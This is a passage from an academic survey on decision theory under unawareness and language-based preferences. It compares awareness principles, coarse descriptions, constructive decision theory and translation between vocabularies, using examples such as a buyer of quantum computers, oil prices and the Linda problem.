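| She is aware of C and Q in both, but Q means "C and QP" in *s* and "C and QP′" in *t* | 8 | 5 | violated | satisfied | violated |

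In the first row, A3 holds and A1 fails. Her list for *q* is C in *s* but C and QP in *t*, so A3 allows the value of *q* to change. A1 does not, because *q* has the same properties in both states. A3 does imply A1 if she is aware of the same properties in both states. This condition is met for any two states she considers possible at once, because an agent in the model always knows what she is aware of. The implication fails, for instance, between the states she is in before and after someone explains QP to her.

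If we require both A1 and A3 in such a case, she must value *q* and *c* equally even after the explanation, when she is aware of QP and could give it as her reason for wanting *q*. By A3, she values them equally beforehand, and by A1, the explanation changes neither value. A1 and A2 together have the same result if she starts out aware only of C. Someone who accepts A2 or A3 and thinks learning about QP may change her mind therefore has to restrict A1 to states in which her awareness is the same.

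The second row shows the familiar case of a definition that changes between states. A2 implies A1 only if both her awareness and the definitions stay the same.

The claim that the three principles are equivalent for a fully aware agent holds only if definitions are fixed. A1 and A3 become the same principle either way. But if an expert is aware of C, Q, QP and QP′, and the definition of Q changes as in the second row, A2 still lets him value *q* at 8 in *s* and 5 in *t*, while A1 and A3 forbid it.

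Halpern and Piermont also describe A1 as weaker than it is. They say that it combines two assumptions: two objects with the same properties in a state have the same value there, and an object with the same properties in two states has the same value in both. Suppose only *q* has QP in *s* and only *c* has it in *t*, and the machines are otherwise alike. Neither assumption applies, since the machines differ in each state and each machine changes between states. But *q* in *s* has the same properties as *c* in *t*, so A1 requires these two values to be equal.

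### What the values leave out

All three principles assume that a given list of properties has the same value in every state. An umbrella has the same properties on a wet day as on a dry one, but most people would rather have it on the wet day. To represent this preference, we would have to add a property such as "would keep her dry today", which the umbrella has only when it rains. This works for most objects whose value depends on circumstances, but the list then includes facts about the weather and the owner as well as the umbrella.

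Halpern and Piermont also take the utilities of 8 and 5 as given. They don't derive them from what the agent believes about the machines, although their story about the investor concerns only his beliefs. This makes it hard to judge A3 as a norm of rationality, because whether the magazine reader should ignore a difference she cannot name surely depends on what she expects that difference to be worth.

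### Is it reasonable to ignore a difference she cannot name?

One could defend A3 by starting from the idea that people should act for reasons they understand. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, propose an axiom that resembles both A2 and A3: an agent is indifferent between two alternatives if the same motivating reasons are true of both. A motivating reason is a proposition that may affect her actual preferences. They leave open what it takes for a proposition to motivate someone, and the choice between A2 and A3 depends on the answer.

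On one account, a proposition can motivate an agent as long as she distinguishes the alternatives of which it is true from the others. Nobody distinguishes worlds with an even number of grains of sand from worlds with an odd number, so that difference motivates nobody. The magazine reader does distinguish quantum computers from other computers, so the fact that *q* is a quantum computer can motivate her, as A2 allows.

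On another account, she also has to understand the proposition "qualitatively", which brings the axiom closer to A3. Dietrich and List give the example of a policy maker who knows that some foreign policies lead to war and others don't, but who does not really understand what a war involves and so is not moved by the difference. This is plausible as a description of how people behave, and Dietrich and List treat the axiom on this account as a psychological hypothesis. But it looks bad as a norm. The policy maker's poor grasp of war is no excuse for treating the policies as equally good, because he knows that they differ in this respect and has good reason to suspect that the difference matters.

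Whether the magazine reader is making a similar mistake depends on what she expects. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study agents who can split a coarsely described option into more specific ones. In their example, an arborist and a baker who have found a rare orange realise that "divide the orange" can mean that one takes the seeds and the other the rind. Their reflection principle requires the value an agent gives an option now to equal the value she expects to give it after drawing the finer distinction:

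*U*₀(*A*) = E[*p* · *u*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *u*₂].

Here *U*₀(*A*) is the present value of option *A*, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values she will assign to its two more specific versions, and *p* is the probability she will assign to the first version if she takes the option. She does not yet know *u*₁, *u*₂ or *p*, so E averages over what she thinks they might be.

Suppose the magazine reader thinks that "quantum computer" covers two kinds of machine, that *q* is equally likely to be either kind, and that if she knew more about them she would value one kind at 8 and the other at 5. The reflection principle implies that *q* is worth 6.5 to her now, but A3 requires her to value it at 5, the same as *c*. The two requirements agree only if the possible values average 5, for example if they are 8 and 2. London and Mohseni also describe Steele and Stefánsson's principle that a rational agent should not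 expect her ranking of options to change as her awareness grows. A buyer who is indifferent now, but expects to prefer *q* once she learns what makes a computer quantum, violates that principle.

A defender of A3 could reply that the agent has no basis for such expectations, because forming them requires her to assign probabilities to her future opinion of distinctions she cannot yet draw. The objection is reasonable for the person who is aware only of C, since her knowledge of the two machines is symmetrical. It is less convincing for the magazine reader, who has read an article about quantum computers and may know what they cost and who buys them. The term "quantum computer" connects this evidence to *q*.

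### Putting a number on the unknown

Neutrality is itself an estimate. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model an agent who thinks that an action might reveal something her present picture of the world cannot explain. If ξ is the probability she gives to this, *v*\* is her guess at what such a discovery would be worth, and *V* is the value of the action if nothing of the kind happens, she values the action at

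ξ · *v*\* + (1 − ξ) · *V*.

With *V* = 5, *v*\* = 8 and ξ = 1/2, the action is worth 6.5. With *v*\* = 5, it is worth 5 whatever ξ is, which corresponds to A3's neutrality. The comparison is loose, because *v*\* is the value of a discovery that overturns her beliefs, not of a property that a machine already has. But the neutral value is only one that *v*\* can take, and nothing in this model makes it more rational than the others.

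In Karni and Vierø's theory, the agent likewise gives the same utility to all the consequences she cannot yet imagine, whichever action leads to them. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that this is too uniform, because people expect good surprises from some actions and bad ones from others. For example, some people feared unheard-of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines. Pharmaceutical companies, however, have reason to hope for surprises, because an unexpected side effect of sildenafil led to its main use, as Viagra.

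In Vierø's vaccination example, a person can get vaccinated or not, and each choice may leave her healthy, leave her sick, or lead to something never seen before. An outside observer therefore distinguishes nine states. If she divides the unknown into "something good" and "something bad", each choice has four possible results and she distinguishes sixteen states. Other people can check whether something new has happened, but not whether she had expected it to be good.

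The magazine reader may expect good things of whatever makes a computer quantum and bad things of whatever makes a food "ultra-processed", even though she cannot define either term. A2 lets her pay more for the computer and less for the food, but A3 requires her to ignore both differences.

She may also be unwilling to settle on a number. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* deals with this by adding a residual state for whatever the decision maker has not foreseen.

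This 2026 paper argues that the residual state would be like any other state if we knew what each choice was worth in it, so the paper assumes only that these values lie within some known set. Suppose the magazine reader is sure that *c* is worth 5 and thinks *q* is worth between 4 and 11. If she looks only at the worst case, she picks *c*, because 5 is more than 4. If she instead minimises her greatest possible regret, meaning the most she could lose by not choosing the other machine, she picks *q*, because she could lose at most 1 with *q* but as much as 6 with *c*. Minimising regret makes her indifferent only when the good and bad possibilities again balance, so that *q* could be better than *c* by exactly as much as it could be worse.

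So A3 is reasonable as a default for someone with no idea whether an unfamiliar property is good or bad, but not as a general requirement of rationality.

### What remains of A1 and A2

A2 does better because it lets her use the evidence that comes with a word. But it also allows an object's value to change with the word when it shouldn't. When the definition of "quantum computer" changes and the value of *q* drops from 8 to 5, the machine itself has not changed. This resembles a framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same thing is described differently. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews theories that represent such behaviour by letting preferences depend on language. A2 allows the drop for both the magazine reader and the expert. The drop makes sense for the reader, since the word was her only sign that *q* had something she wanted. But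 the expert can see that *q* still has QP, and if QP is what he wanted, he has no reason to value the machine less.

A2 is also too strict in cases like the two reds. A1 avoids this problem, but it allows someone who is aware only of C and has noticed nothing to have an arbitrary preference. For her, A1 makes more sense as a condition on what she *ought* to prefer. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons, which bear on what a person ought to prefer whether or not they motivate her. If QP makes a machine better for her purposes, that is a normative reason to choose *q*, even though she cannot have QP in mind. A friend who is aware of QP could correctly advise her to buy *q*, but under both A2 and A3, she may not value *q* more until the friend has given her a word for the difference.

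## How does the available language limit what can be distinguished and ranked?

Under A2, the magazine reader may prefer the quantum computer because she has a term for it, so her vocabulary limits what she can prefer. Several other decision theories tie preference to language more generally by starting from descriptions, such as rules and instructions, instead of a given list of states. Few of them are about unawareness, but they show how much a person's choices can depend on the words she has.

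### Picking things out and ranking them

A speaker can pick out one tree in a row of unnamed trees by saying "the third tree from the right". In *Economics and Language*, Rubinstein (2000) asks which relations make this possible. "To the left of" works for the trees, but "clockwise of" fails on a clock face without numbers, because anything she can say about three o'clock is also true of four o'clock. For a finite set of objects, Rubinstein shows that a relation lets her pick out any object from any group if and only if it puts all the objects in a single line. In a group of two, exactly one object must stand in the relation to the other, or nothing separates them. In a group of three, the relation must not run in a circle. The same kind of symmetry keeps the magazine reader from separating QP from QP′.

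In the 1970s, Rubinstein had already raised a similar question about rankings. In *Definable Preferences*, Rubinstein (1998) calls a preference definable in a language if some formula of the language is true of exactly those pairs in which the agent prefers the first thing to the second. He is thinking of people who talk through a decision before they make it, and of families and firms, which can hardly avoid doing so. "As many guns as possible, and only then food" is an easy rule to state. The utility function log(*x*₁ + 1) · *x*₂, a typical textbook example for two goods, corresponds to no rule that anyone would state in everyday language.

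One of his examples is a person who compares cars by price, safety and their ranking in a consumer report. Her formula can mention how one car compares with another on each criterion, but not the names of the cars. "Prefer the car that wins on most criteria" is definable in this language, but it does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three cars rank, from best to worst, *a*, *b*, *c* on price; *b*, *c*, *a* on safety; and *c*, *a*, *b* in the report. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each by two criteria to one.

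Rubinstein points out that combining several criteria into one ranking is the problem of social choice theory, with criteria in place of voters. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem therefore applies. Suppose each criterion ranks three or more cars without ties. Then any definable rule that always produces a ranking and favors a car that is better on every criterion must rank the cars by a single criterion. To trade price against safety, a buyer needs a language that can express *how much* cheaper one car is than another.

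### Choices as instructions

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, drop Savage's assumption that a decision comes with a list of states and outcomes. Their agent ranks simple programs instead. The shortest are basic choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". Longer ones join two programs with a test, a statement that is true or false. For example, "if *t* then *a* else *b*" means doing *a* if *t* is true and *b* otherwise.

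Suppose a shop offers the magazine reader a machine without a label. Her basic choices are to buy it or to keep her money, and her only test is "this is a quantum computer". Up to equivalence there are four programs, and she ranks them in this order:

1. If it is a quantum computer, buy it; otherwise keep the money.
2. Buy it.
3. Keep the money.
4. If it is a quantum computer, keep the money; otherwise buy it.

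The main axiom, cancellation, limits which rankings are allowed. Whether the machine is a quantum computer or a conventional one, programs 1 and 4 together involve buying once and keeping the money once, and so do programs 2 and 3. The axiom therefore requires that if she likes 1 at least as much as 2, she likes 3 at least as much as 4. Her ranking satisfies this.

Blume and colleagues prove that a complete ranking satisfies cancellation if and only if we can find states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which it is a ranking by expected utility. The states can be the possible combinations of answers to her tests, leaving out any that contradict what she takes for granted. Here there are two states, quantum and conventional. If keeping the money has a utility of 0, both of the following assignments produce her ranking:

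| Program | Chance of quantum 1/2; buying is worth 2 if quantum, −1 if not | Chance of quantum 9/10; buying is worth 1 if quantum, −8 if not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If quantum, buy; otherwise keep | 1 | 0.9 |
| Buy | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 |
| If quantum, keep; otherwise buy | −0.5 | −0.8 |

So we can't tell from her ranking whether she is unsure what the machine is or almost certain. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that their representation is not unique, and that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if we have some independent reason for choosing these outcomes.

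With *n* basic tests there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of answers. An expert who can also test for QP and QP′ has more states than the magazine reader, and can give the instruction "if it has QP, buy it". The magazine reader can't write an equivalent program. But the list of tests is given in the model, just as the states are in Savage's, and the reader's two states give her no indication that a test is missing.

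### One event under two descriptions

Tests are sentences, so an agent can treat two tests differently even if they describe the same event. Blume and colleagues apply this to a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and others on treatments for lung cancer. One group of participants read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Another group read the same figures as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

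In the model, a participant compares "if *t* then surgery else *x*" with "if *t* then radiation else *x*", where *t* states the figures and *x* is any other choice. She treats "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as the same test only if their equivalence is part of her theory, which is the set of statements she takes to be true in every state. If it is, the axioms imply that she is indifferent between programs that differ only in this wording.

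A buyer who has the terms "quantum computer" and "computer with QP" but doesn't know that they are equivalent is in the same position as these participants. The magazine reader is in a different position because she has only one of the two terms. Teaching the participants an equivalence would remove the difference between the groups, but the magazine reader would first have to learn a new term.

The review *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* collects similar findings from experiments with money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. People refuse more often when the experimenters call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another experiment, people chose between an equal split and an unequal one with a larger total. Calling the equal split "more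 fair" or the unequal split "more generous" made people more likely to choose the split described that way.

Not all of these effects are reliable. Some experimenters found that people share more when the task is described as taking money from someone rather than giving it, but several others did not. The review also reports no known econometric study of how much of people's behavior language-based models explain. Participants presumably understood all the words in these experiments, so the results show that wording affects choice, but not that people value things they cannot describe.

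### Coarse languages

In the language-based games of Bjorndahl and colleagues, utilities depend on complete descriptions of the situation, so changing the language changes what the players can care about. One of their examples adds a twist to the prisoner's dilemma, which has these payoffs for Alice and Bob:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
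| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, neither player wants to live up to low expectations. Alice loses 6 if she defects and Bob believes she will, and the same goes for Bob. If the language can describe only their moves, there are four situations, one for each pair of moves, so Alice cannot have this preference. She can have it if we add the sentence "Bob believes that Alice will defect" to the language.

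Because "believes" here means "is sure", the game has no equilibrium, even if the players may randomize. In an equilibrium, each player does what is best for her and everyone's beliefs are correct. If Bob is sure that Alice will defect, she does better by cooperating, so he is wrong. If he is not sure, she does better by defecting, so correct beliefs would make him sure.

Suppose the language can express probabilities, and Alice loses 6 times the probability that Bob gives to her defecting. If each player defects with probability 2/7 and both know this, then cooperating and defecting are both worth 15/7 to each of them, so this is an equilibrium. The coarse language excluded it because Alice could care only about whether Bob was sure, not about how likely he thought she was to defect.

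The review applies the same idea to shopping. If a shopper's utility depends only on whether a price is in the $55–$59.99 range or the $60–$64.99 range, she treats $59.98 and $59.99 alike but may care a lot about the cent between $59.99 and $60. If she thinks of prices as "around $20,000" or "around $300", she may drive five kilometers to save $50 on a $300 purchase but not on a $20,000 one, because $19,950 is still around $20,000 but $250 is not around $300.

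A coarse language for probabilities can also account for the Allais paradox. Most people prefer gamble 1a to 1b and gamble 2b to 2a, although no utilities allow both preferences if we use the exact probabilities. Suppose instead that a person hears any chance from 85% up to 95% as "likely" and treats it as 0.9, hears 10% and 11% as "unlikely" and treats them as 0.1, and hears 1% as "a slight chance" and treats it as 0.025. With the review's utilities of 1 for $1 million, 3 for $5 million and −10 for nothing, the gambles have these values:

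| Gamble | Value with exact probabilities | Value with coarse words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 1b: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 2a: 11% chance of $1 million, 89% of nothing | −8.79 | −8.9 |
| 2b: 10% chance of $5 million, 90% of nothing | −8.7 | −8.7 |

With exact probabilities, 1b and 2b are each better than the alternative by 0.09. With coarse words, she prefers 1a and 2b, as most people do. (Her weights for 1b add up to 1.025, but rescaling them to 1 doesn't change the result.)

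The review describes these people as using two languages, a rich one to describe the world and a coarser one for their utilities. They are not unaware of anything. The shopper knows that $59.98 is less than $59.99, whereas the magazine reader lacks the word QP in both languages. Coarse utilities can also be useful. *The benefits of coarse preferences* (2025) finds that in one class of games, players treat each other better than in ordinary equilibria if they all group payoffs together.

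### Ranking vague descriptions

A person may prefer "a banana" to "an apple" but change her mind if the choice is between a slightly overripe, dented Chiquita banana and a crisp British Gala apple weighing 185 grams. Piermont and Pivato (2024) use this example in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*. No finite description of an apple covers everything that might matter to her, so economists can only observe how she ranks descriptions. Piermont and Pivato ask when those rankings are enough to work out how she ranks the things described.

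Their model starts with a set of descriptions. For any descriptions *a* and *b*, the set also contains "*a* and *b*" and "*a* or *b*". It need not contain "not *a*", since someone may have an idea of all apples without having an idea of all non-apples. A description is more specific than another if it describes a further specification of the same possibilities, as "Gala apple" does for "apple". The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the descriptions, with two conditions:

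- Axiom 1: if *a* is more specific than *b*, she likes *a* at least as much as *b*.
- Axiom 2: if she strictly prefers *a* to *b* and *a*′ to *b*, she strictly prefers "*a* or *a*′" to *b*.

Piermont and Pivato prove that these axioms hold if and only if we can find a set of outcomes, and a ranking of those outcomes, such that she likes *a* at least as much as *b* exactly when

for every outcome *x* that fits *a*, there is an outcome *y* that fits *b* such that *x* is at least as good as *y*.

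If every description has a worst outcome, the agent compares descriptions by their worst outcomes. She prefers "banana" to "apple" because the worst banana is better than the worst apple.

In the theorem, Piermont and Pivato construct outcomes instead of assuming them. Each outcome is a consistent list of the descriptions that are true of it. They then rank the outcomes with a second formula, under which *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every description true of *y*, the agent likes some description true of *x* at least as much.

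Suppose an agent likes heavier apples and describes each apple by a minimum and a maximum weight in grams, each with finitely many decimals. No description picks out a weight of exactly 185⅓ grams, because any range that includes it also includes other weights. But her choices still show that she prefers an apple of this weight to one of 185.3 grams. The description "at least 185.33 and less than 185.34 grams" is true of the heavier apple and guarantees at least 185.33 grams, while no description that is true of the lighter apple guarantees more than 185.3 grams.

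Choices can therefore reveal how she ranks things that no description singles out, but not how she ranks things that no description separates. Suppose conventional computers are worth 5, and "quantum computer" covers machines with QP, worth 8, and machines with QP′, worth 4. If none of her descriptions separates the two kinds, the construction treats them as a single outcome. She values "quantum computer" at 4 and prefers "conventional computer". Raising the value of the machines with QP from 8 to 80 would not change any of her choices.

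### How much depends on caution

Axiom 1 requires the agent to like a more specific description at least as much as a less specific one, so she must like "rotten apple" at least as much as "apple". This makes sense only if she already expects the worst when she hears "apple". Piermont and Pivato have in mind people such as negotiators who see the other side as an adversary, and bureaucrats who ask how a decision could go badly wrong. The axiom also makes a description that is true of nothing at least as good as any other, because it is more specific than all of them and has no bad cases.

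Someone who averages over the possibilities violates Axiom 1, so the theorem does not apply to her. For example, if she thinks both kinds of quantum computer are equally likely, she values "quantum computer" at 6 but "quantum computer of the worse kind" at only 4.

It does have a counterpart for people who expect the best, for example because they will get to choose the apple themselves. We reverse the axioms, so that a more specific description is never better, and she compares the best outcomes instead of the worst. She values "quantum computer" at 8 and prefers it to "conventional computer", and the machines worth 4 have no effect on her choices. An economist who wrongly assumed she was cautious would conclude that the worst quantum computer was better than the worst conventional one. To avoid this mistake, the economist could check whether she ever prefers the vaguer of two descriptions,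 which a cautious person never does.

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, propose another way to value a vague option. Building on the programs of Blume and colleagues, they let a description specify what an action brings about as well as when to take it. The action "bring it about that φ" leads from each state to the "closest" state in which φ is true, and we infer from the agent's preferences which state counts as closest. She therefore acts as if she first made the option definite and then calculated its expected utility. For example, "get a quantum computer" is worth 8 if the closest state in which she has one gives her a machine with QP, and 4 if it gives her one with QP′, so the description has no value until we know how she fills in what it leaves out. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends this approach to sequences of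 actions.

### Which predicates are basic?

A critic could object that results like these depend on an arbitrary choice of basic predicates. Suppose a shop paints each computer's case red or blue, and its lid red or blue. We can take "red case" and "red lid" as basic and define "matching" as "both or neither of these". We can just as well take "red case" and "matching" as basic and define "red lid" as "both or neither of these". The two languages can express the same conditions.

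A problem with A3 is that the preferences it allows can depend on which properties we treat as basic, even when the customer and the objects stay the same. Suppose a customer notices only whether a computer's case and lid match in color. One computer is entirely red, and another has a red case and a blue lid. If "matching" is a basic property, she is aware of a property that separates the computers, and A3 lets her prefer the red one. If "matching" is instead a concept that we define from the two colors, she is aware of no properties, and A3 requires her to value the computers equally.

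A2 allows her preference in both cases, because it compares all the terms she is aware of, whether they stand for properties or concepts. This seems a good reason to prefer A2 to A3. A2 still depends on which terms she has, but that is a fact about her rather than the theorist's choice.

In *An étude in modeling the definability of equilibrium*, Rubinstein and Yıldız (2021) respond to the general objection by saying that they consider it a merit of a model that its results depend on the language. They study how to assign objects to people when someone has to justify the assignment in words. To make one of their examples concrete, suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo all want the same flat. Ann is a nurse and a parent, Bob is a parent and a local resident, and Cleo is a nurse and a local resident. The housing office has to name a property that the winner has and the others lack. It can't, because two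 of them share each property. If it may also cite the *lack* of a property, it can choose Bob as the only one who is not a nurse. Officials who have to give their reasons in words are limited in this way, so a good model should include the limit.

This reply is convincing if the language belongs to the people in the model, but less so if the theorist picks it. Rubinstein's study of debates shows how much the choice can matter. A listener wants to know which of two debaters is supported by the evidence from most of five cities, but has time for only two arguments. If the rules may refer to any list of cities, the best format lets one debater answer the other, and it gives the wrong result in 3 of the 32 possible cases. Letting a single debater present both arguments gives the wrong result in 4. If the rules may only distinguish Far Eastern cities from the rest, the single-debater format still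 fails in 4 cases, but the answering rule Rubinstein suggests fails in 7.

Piermont and Pivato's model has no basic predicates, which allows a different reply. It uses only the set of available descriptions and the relation "more specific than". Both ways of describing the painted computers produce the same set, so we never have to decide which descriptions are basic. The customer who notices only whether the parts match has a smaller set. But such a set doesn't show whether someone understands a description fully. "Quantum computer" would look the same in the magazine reader's set whether or not she was missing part of its definition. To represent her as partially aware, a theorist has to say which properties define the concept, and so has to treat some properties as basic.

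## What is lost when one person describes an object to another?

A buyer often learns about a machine from someone else's description, and the two may not share a vocabulary. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) study what happens when the listener has to put a statement into his own words.

In their example, two people discuss the price of a barrel of oil. One describes prices in steps of $10, and the other in steps of 100 yuan, which is exactly $15 here. Some of their statements match, such as "¥400 to ¥600" and "$60 to $90". But "¥500 to ¥700" means $75 to $105, and the dollar speaker has no way to say that. He can approximate it in two ways:

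- The inner translation is the most general statement in his language that implies the original. Here it is "$80 to $100".
- The outer translation is the most specific statement in his language that the original implies. Here it is "$70 to $110".

If he trusts the yuan speaker, he learns from her statement only that the outer translation is true. He would have to know that the inner translation is true to be sure that she was right. If he finds that the price is in the $70 to $80 band, he can neither confirm nor reject her statement.

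Translating a statement in pieces can lose more than translating it whole. The inner translation of "¥400 to ¥500" is "$60 to $70", and the inner translation of "¥500 to ¥600" is "$80 to $90". Joining these with "or" leaves out $70 to $80, even though "¥400 to ¥600" has an exact translation.

### The conditions on a translation

The main condition ties the inner translation in one direction to the outer translation in the other. If η is a yuan statement and λ a dollar statement, then

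η implies the inner translation of λ if and only if the outer translation of η implies λ.

In other words, checking whether η is at least as specific as λ must give the same answer in either language. This rules out translations that are vaguer than they need to be. Suppose the dollar speaker translated "¥500 to ¥700" outward as "$60 to $110", and let λ be "$70 to $120". The inner translation of λ is "¥500 to ¥800". "¥500 to ¥700" implies "¥500 to ¥800", but "$60 to $110" does not imply "$70 to $120", so the two answers differ.

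Guerdjikova and colleagues call a translation consistent if it meets this condition and two others. First, the inner translation of a statement must imply its outer translation. Second, if a statement has an outer translation, the inner translation of its negation must be the negation of that outer translation, restricted to possibilities both speakers are aware of. For example, the inner translation of "not ¥500 to ¥700" is "below $70 or at least $110".

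A statement has an exact translation if its inner and outer translations are the same. If translation is consistent, we can test for this by translating the statement outward into the other language, then outward again into its own, and checking whether it comes back unchanged. "¥500 to ¥700" becomes "$70 to $110" and comes back as "¥400 to ¥800", so it has no exact translation. Translating inward and then outward is not a reliable test, because the same statement becomes "$80 to $100" and comes back unchanged.

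### One set of states for two languages

The main theorem is that a translation is consistent exactly when both languages can be read as partial descriptions of one joint state space. Each statement in either language then corresponds to a set of states. The inner translation is the largest set the listener can describe that fits inside the speaker's set, and the outer translation is the smallest one that contains it. The theorem assumes that both languages are complete, meaning that any collection of statements, even an infinite one, has a most general statement that implies all of them and a most specific one that all of them imply. This holds for any language that can express only finitely many different things.

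Between $0 and $30, the joint state space for oil needs four states: $0–10, $10–15, $15–20 and $20–30. Neither speaker can single out $10–15 alone, but together they can if he says "$10 to $20" and she says "below ¥100" ($15). They can translate exactly only statements that use steps of $30, or ¥200. The projections of Heifetz and colleagues do not help here, because they go only from a richer vocabulary to a poorer one, and neither of these vocabularies is richer than the other.

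The theorem shows that a theorist who starts with consistent translations doesn't have to assume a joint state space as well, because the translations already determine one. It does not guarantee that people can communicate. Two speakers with nothing in common also have consistent translations and a joint state space, made of two separate halves. Their translations are useless because, apart from contradictions, no statement by either speaker has an outer translation, and every inner translation is a contradiction.

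### Missing a distinction and missing a possibility

So far, both speakers have considered the same range of prices and only divided it differently. Guerdjikova and colleagues call this coarse awareness, meaning that a person's language cannot distinguish between two possibilities. With restricted awareness, a person leaves out a possibility altogether and implicitly treats every statement of it as false.

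Suppose the yuan speaker knows that oil prices can be negative, but the dollar speaker has never thought of this. When she says "below ¥200", the inner translation is "below $30", which to him means $0 to $30. There is no outer translation, because nothing he can say covers negative prices. He may well not notice, because he can convert ¥200 to $30 and think he has understood her exactly. (The example is about Brent crude, but the futures that fell below zero in April 2020 were for West Texas Intermediate. Brent fell only to $9.12, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Crude oil prices briefly traded below $0 in spring 2020* (2021).)

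Restricted awareness also affects negation. In another example, an English speaker and a Spanish speaker discuss animals that are mammals or lay eggs, and only the English speaker has heard of the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. The Spanish speaker's *mamífero* translates exactly into English as "mammal that does not lay eggs". But the negations of the two expressions don't match, because only the English negation includes the platypus. The English speaker's "mammal" also has no outer translation into Spanish.

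Guerdjikova and colleagues point out that restricted awareness makes some of a person's probabilities wrong, whereas coarse awareness need not. The dollar speaker, for example, is wrongly certain that the price will not be negative. The magazine reader's awareness is coarse if "quantum computer" covers both machines with QP and machines with QP′, which she can't tell apart.

### From one probability to a range

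Suppose the dollar speaker gives these probabilities to tomorrow's price:

| Price | $70–80 | $80–90 | $90–100 | $100–110 | Any other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

He assigns a probability of 0.4 to "$80 to $100" and 0.7 to "$70 to $110", so his probability for "¥500 to ¥700" lies between 0.4 and 0.7. An offer to pay him $100 if the price is between ¥500 and ¥700 is therefore worth between $40 and $70 to him. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning that a person has no single probability for an event. Here the ambiguity comes only from his vocabulary, because he has a definite probability for everything he can say.

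*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) describes a patient in a similar position. He gives probability 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests have ruled out C2. The patient had no probability for "not C2", but it must lie between 3/4 (the probability of "A or B") and 1. His new probability for A therefore lies between 1/2 and 2/3, depending on how much of C's probability he assigns to C2.

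The same reasoning applies to the magazine reader, who thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a boxed computer in a shop is a quantum computer. Suppose a computer is worth 8 to her with QP and 5 without it, and "quantum computer" covers machines with QP and machines with QP′. Nothing she can say about the machine guarantees QP, so the inner translation of "it has QP" is a contradiction. The outer translation is "it is a quantum computer". The probability of QP is therefore between 0 and 0.6, and the machine is worth between 5 and 6.8 to her.

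The seller, whom she trusts, tells her that the machine has QP. If she keeps only the outer translation, she learns only that it is a quantum computer. For her, the probability of QP is then anywhere between 0 and 1, so the machine is worth between 5 and 8. The seller has told her the one fact that makes it worth 8, but the lower end of her range is still 5. If she judges a description by its worst case, as Piermont and Pivato's agents do, she will not pay more for the machine than for a conventional computer.

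### One description, several acts

The dollar speaker understands the words but has fewer distinctions than he needs. People can also interpret the same words differently. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) shows that their beliefs may then diverge, even if they started with the same beliefs and fully understand that the message is ambiguous. The economist Robert Aumann had argued in 1987 that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

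*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) even allows for a listener who may make mistakes in logic. We can infer what she takes statements to mean from how she bets. She takes φ to imply ψ if adding φ to the winning conditions of a bet never makes it more valuable to her when ψ is already one of them. As long as her preferences over bets are transitive and she likes each bet at least as much as itself, we can find a set of states that represents her understanding. She takes φ to imply ψ exactly when ψ is true in every state in that set where φ is true.

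They illustrate this with a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Eighty-five percent thought it more likely that she was a bank teller *and* active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. They may have heard "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", or they may have heard "and" as "or". Bets can separate these explanations. Suppose a participant already wins a bet if Linda is "a bank teller and a feminist". Adding "a bank teller" as another way to win is worthless to a participant who hears "and" as "or", but not to one who hears "bank teller" as excluding feminists.

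Now suppose someone describes two acts to a listener who hears "bank teller" as excluding feminists:

- *f* pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she is not.
- *g* pays 3 if Linda is a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist, and 1 if she is not a bank teller.

If Linda is both, the listener thinks that "a bank teller and a feminist" is true, but so is "not a bank teller". The description of *g* then specifies two payoffs, so it matches more than one act in her mind. With some made-up probabilities, the payoffs are:

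| Linda is | Probability | *f* as meant | *f* as heard | *g* as meant | *g* as heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| only a bank teller | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| both | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 or 3 |
| only a feminist | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.4 |

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume that a cautious listener prefers one act to another only if its lowest possible expected value is above the other's highest. As the speaker means the two acts, *f* always pays 1 more than *g*. But for the listener, *f*'s lowest expected value is 2.2 and *g*'s highest is 2.4, so she does not prefer *f*. The same happens whenever she thinks Linda has at least a one-half chance of being both. If she realizes that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller, she will prefer *f*, although she has learned nothing new about Linda.

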